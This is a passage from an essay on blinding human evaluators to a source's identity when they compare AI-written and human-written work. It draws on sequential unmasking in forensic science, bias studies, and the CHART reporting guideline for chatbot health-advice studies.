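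3. The manager scores both briefings and writes down her reasons and how confident she is.
4. She checks the important claims against the contract and records a second score.
5. The assistant tells her who wrote each briefing.
6. She decides whether to rely on either one, and logs any change to a score with the reason for it.

A comparison of the sources should count only the scores given before the reveal. The final decision can also use the sources' track records. If the manager notes that the AI system misread two contracts last month, she has a good reason to check its figures again. If she lowers a score only because the author was an AI, the log will show that the label changed her rating.

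An evaluator comparing an AI's briefing with a colleague's will sometimes recheck the AI's because she knows its source, and find a real error. Before she corrects the comparison, she should give her colleague's briefing the same extra check. Otherwise she will catch a larger share of the errors made by the source she trusts less.

### The precedent in forensic science

Forensic examiners often compare a trace from a crime scene, such as a smudged fingerprint, with a reference sample from a suspect. They need the reference sample, but seeing it too early can lead them to find matching features in an unclear trace. A 2008 letter, *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed reducing this risk in DNA analysis by having examiners analyze and document the trace before they see the reference sample.

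An FBI error shows why the order matters. After the Madrid train bombings, senior examiners wrongly concluded with "100%" certainty that a fingerprint from the scene belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, explain that the examiners compared the prints side by side without first analyzing each one alone. They also knew that Mayfield was on an FBI watch list, and those who verified the match knew the first examiner's conclusion. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory later put more emphasis on working from the evidence to the suspect, partly in response to this case.

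The 2008 procedure let examiners change their analysis freely after seeing the reference sample, provided they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, object that a log makes biased changes easier to see but doesn't prevent them. Their version, linear sequential unmasking, also limits the changes. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add to their first analysis but not delete from it. It could also have examiners state their confidence at the start, then prohibit changes to high-confidence judgments or send them to a second examiner for blind review.

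The confidence rule would suit the manager. If she is certain that a briefing is wrong, then changes her mind on learning that it came from a trusted colleague, someone who doesn't know who wrote it should review it.

A worksheet for examiners by Quigley-McBride and colleagues helps explain why evaluators should see a source's record late rather than never. It rates each kind of information, up to a maximum of 5, for how strongly it could bias an examiner and how irrelevant it is to the task. Another examiner's decision about the same evidence gets a 4 for biasing power and a 5 for irrelevance. Results from similar past cases also get a 4 for biasing power, but only a 3 for irrelevance. A source's record is most like those past results, because it can bias a judgment but also contains useful information.

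### Does the procedure work?

There is good evidence of the bias that unmasking is meant to address. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after being led to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

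Some of those changes may have been noise. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite another study in which fingerprint experts reached a different conclusion 10% of the time when they examined the same prints twice. The two studies used different prints and examiners, so the 7-point difference isn't a reliable estimate of the bias. For AI outputs, an organizer could measure the noise by asking some evaluators to reconsider their scores without learning the source. If they changed 8% of their scores, and evaluators who learned the source changed 20%, the reveal would account for about 12 points.

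There is much less evidence for the remedy. In 2022, Quigley-McBride and colleagues wrote that researchers had discussed linear sequential unmasking "conceptually" and left laboratories to work out how to use it. CSAFE, a US research center for forensic statistics, reported that Quigley-McBride was looking for laboratories to help test the worksheet's effectiveness. The procedure's logic is sound, but that doesn't establish how many errors it would prevent in forensic work, let alone in evaluations of AI outputs.

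Evaluators who score an output blind and then learn its source may be reluctant to change their score, even when the source's record gives them good reason to. A useful experiment would randomly assign evaluators to know the source from the start, to learn it after a blind judgment, or never to learn it. If the outputs contained known errors, researchers could count how many wrong outputs each group was willing to rely on.

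### Who can judge blind

The procedure can't blind the manager if she watched the AI work, or wrote its prompt and saw its answer arrive. In interactive use, the screen, the speed of the replies and the way a system handles follow-up questions can also identify it. A neutral chat window like Arena's can hide which model is answering, but users still know they are talking to an AI.

Someone else can usually judge blind instead. The manager could write down her requirements before work begins, and a colleague who hasn't seen the prompt or the process could score both briefings against them. Her view of how easy the AI system was to work with can't be blind, so she should report it separately.

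The hospital physicians in Ben Shitrit and colleagues' study could judge the answers blind only when researchers queried the models for them. Citation checking and statistical analysis were easier to blind. An independent researcher assessed the citations without knowing the source of each answer or the physicians' ratings. Another blinded researcher, who had not helped collect the data, ran the statistical analysis. This was a sensible precaution because several of the study's authors worked for its sponsor.

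People who handle the outputs before anyone rates them are easy to overlook. In Ozcan and Allaf's study of orthodontic advice, the three raters received coded answers in shuffled order. But Ozcan and Allaf, who knew which model had written each answer, had already excluded those they judged to be cut off. They excluded 48 of the 360 answers, all written by Gemini in Turkish.

Many of those answers visibly stopped mid-sentence, so most of the exclusions were probably right. But an automatic search for missing final punctuation flagged 52 of Claude's 60 English answers and 51 of Gemini's 60 Turkish ones. Ozcan and Allaf kept all of Claude's, explaining that many complete answers ended in formatting instead of a full stop. They agreed on 168 of the 170 answers flagged for being short, but they shared knowledge of the models. Reviewers without that knowledge could have made the same decisions,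 and readers would have had less reason to suspect bias.

### What authors should disclose

CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, is a guideline for studies that evaluate health advice from chatbots. Huo, Collins and colleagues developed it from a review of 137 studies, a survey of 531 people and meetings of a 48-member panel (*Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, 2025). The checklist has 12 items and 39 subitems. It doesn't cover randomized trials or studies that follow patients over time, but the developers encourage researchers reporting such studies to use it alongside the guidelines for those designs.

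A subitem in the CHART Collaborative's *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (2025) requires authors to state whether evaluators knew which chatbot they were assessing. The guideline explains that evaluators may favor or dislike particular models, especially as they gain experience with them, and adds that blinding may also apply to comparisons with other chatbots or with clinicians. The subitem requires only disclosure, so authors can comply by saying that nobody was blinded, as the guideline's invented example does.

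The guideline suggests showing that blinding worked by measuring how well evaluators agree, or by giving them prepared examples of better and worse answers. Neither method shows whether evaluators recognized the source. Evaluators who all recognize a model and dislike it will agree with one another, and they may still tell good answers from bad ones. Asking them to guess the source is a more direct test, though guesses can be hard to interpret. The checklist also has authors publish all of the chatbot's answers, which may be more useful here because readers can look for giveaway features themselves.

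Readers use *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* to rate the risk of bias in a study as low, high or unclear. Missing information leads to a rating of "unclear", so not reporting blinding counts against a study. More than half of the healthcare evaluations in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* didn't say whether evaluators were blinded, so this would affect many of them.

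Calling a study "blinded" isn't enough either. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* notes that up to 11 groups in a trial may need separate consideration, and that researchers in one survey used "double-blind" in 15 ways. The 2010 CONSORT guidelines therefore told authors to drop the term and report who was blinded, what information was hidden from them and how. CHART's subitem covers only the blinding of evaluators to the chatbot's identity. In a study like Ozcan and Allaf's, authors should also report whether the people who excluded answers knew the model, as Ozcan and Allaf did.

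A report on a staged evaluation also needs to include when the evaluators learned the source and how many scores they changed afterward. For the two briefings, the manager could write: "A colleague who had not seen the prompt scored both briefings without names, in random order. I knew who wrote each one and checked the exit cost myself. My colleague then learned the sources and changed no scores."
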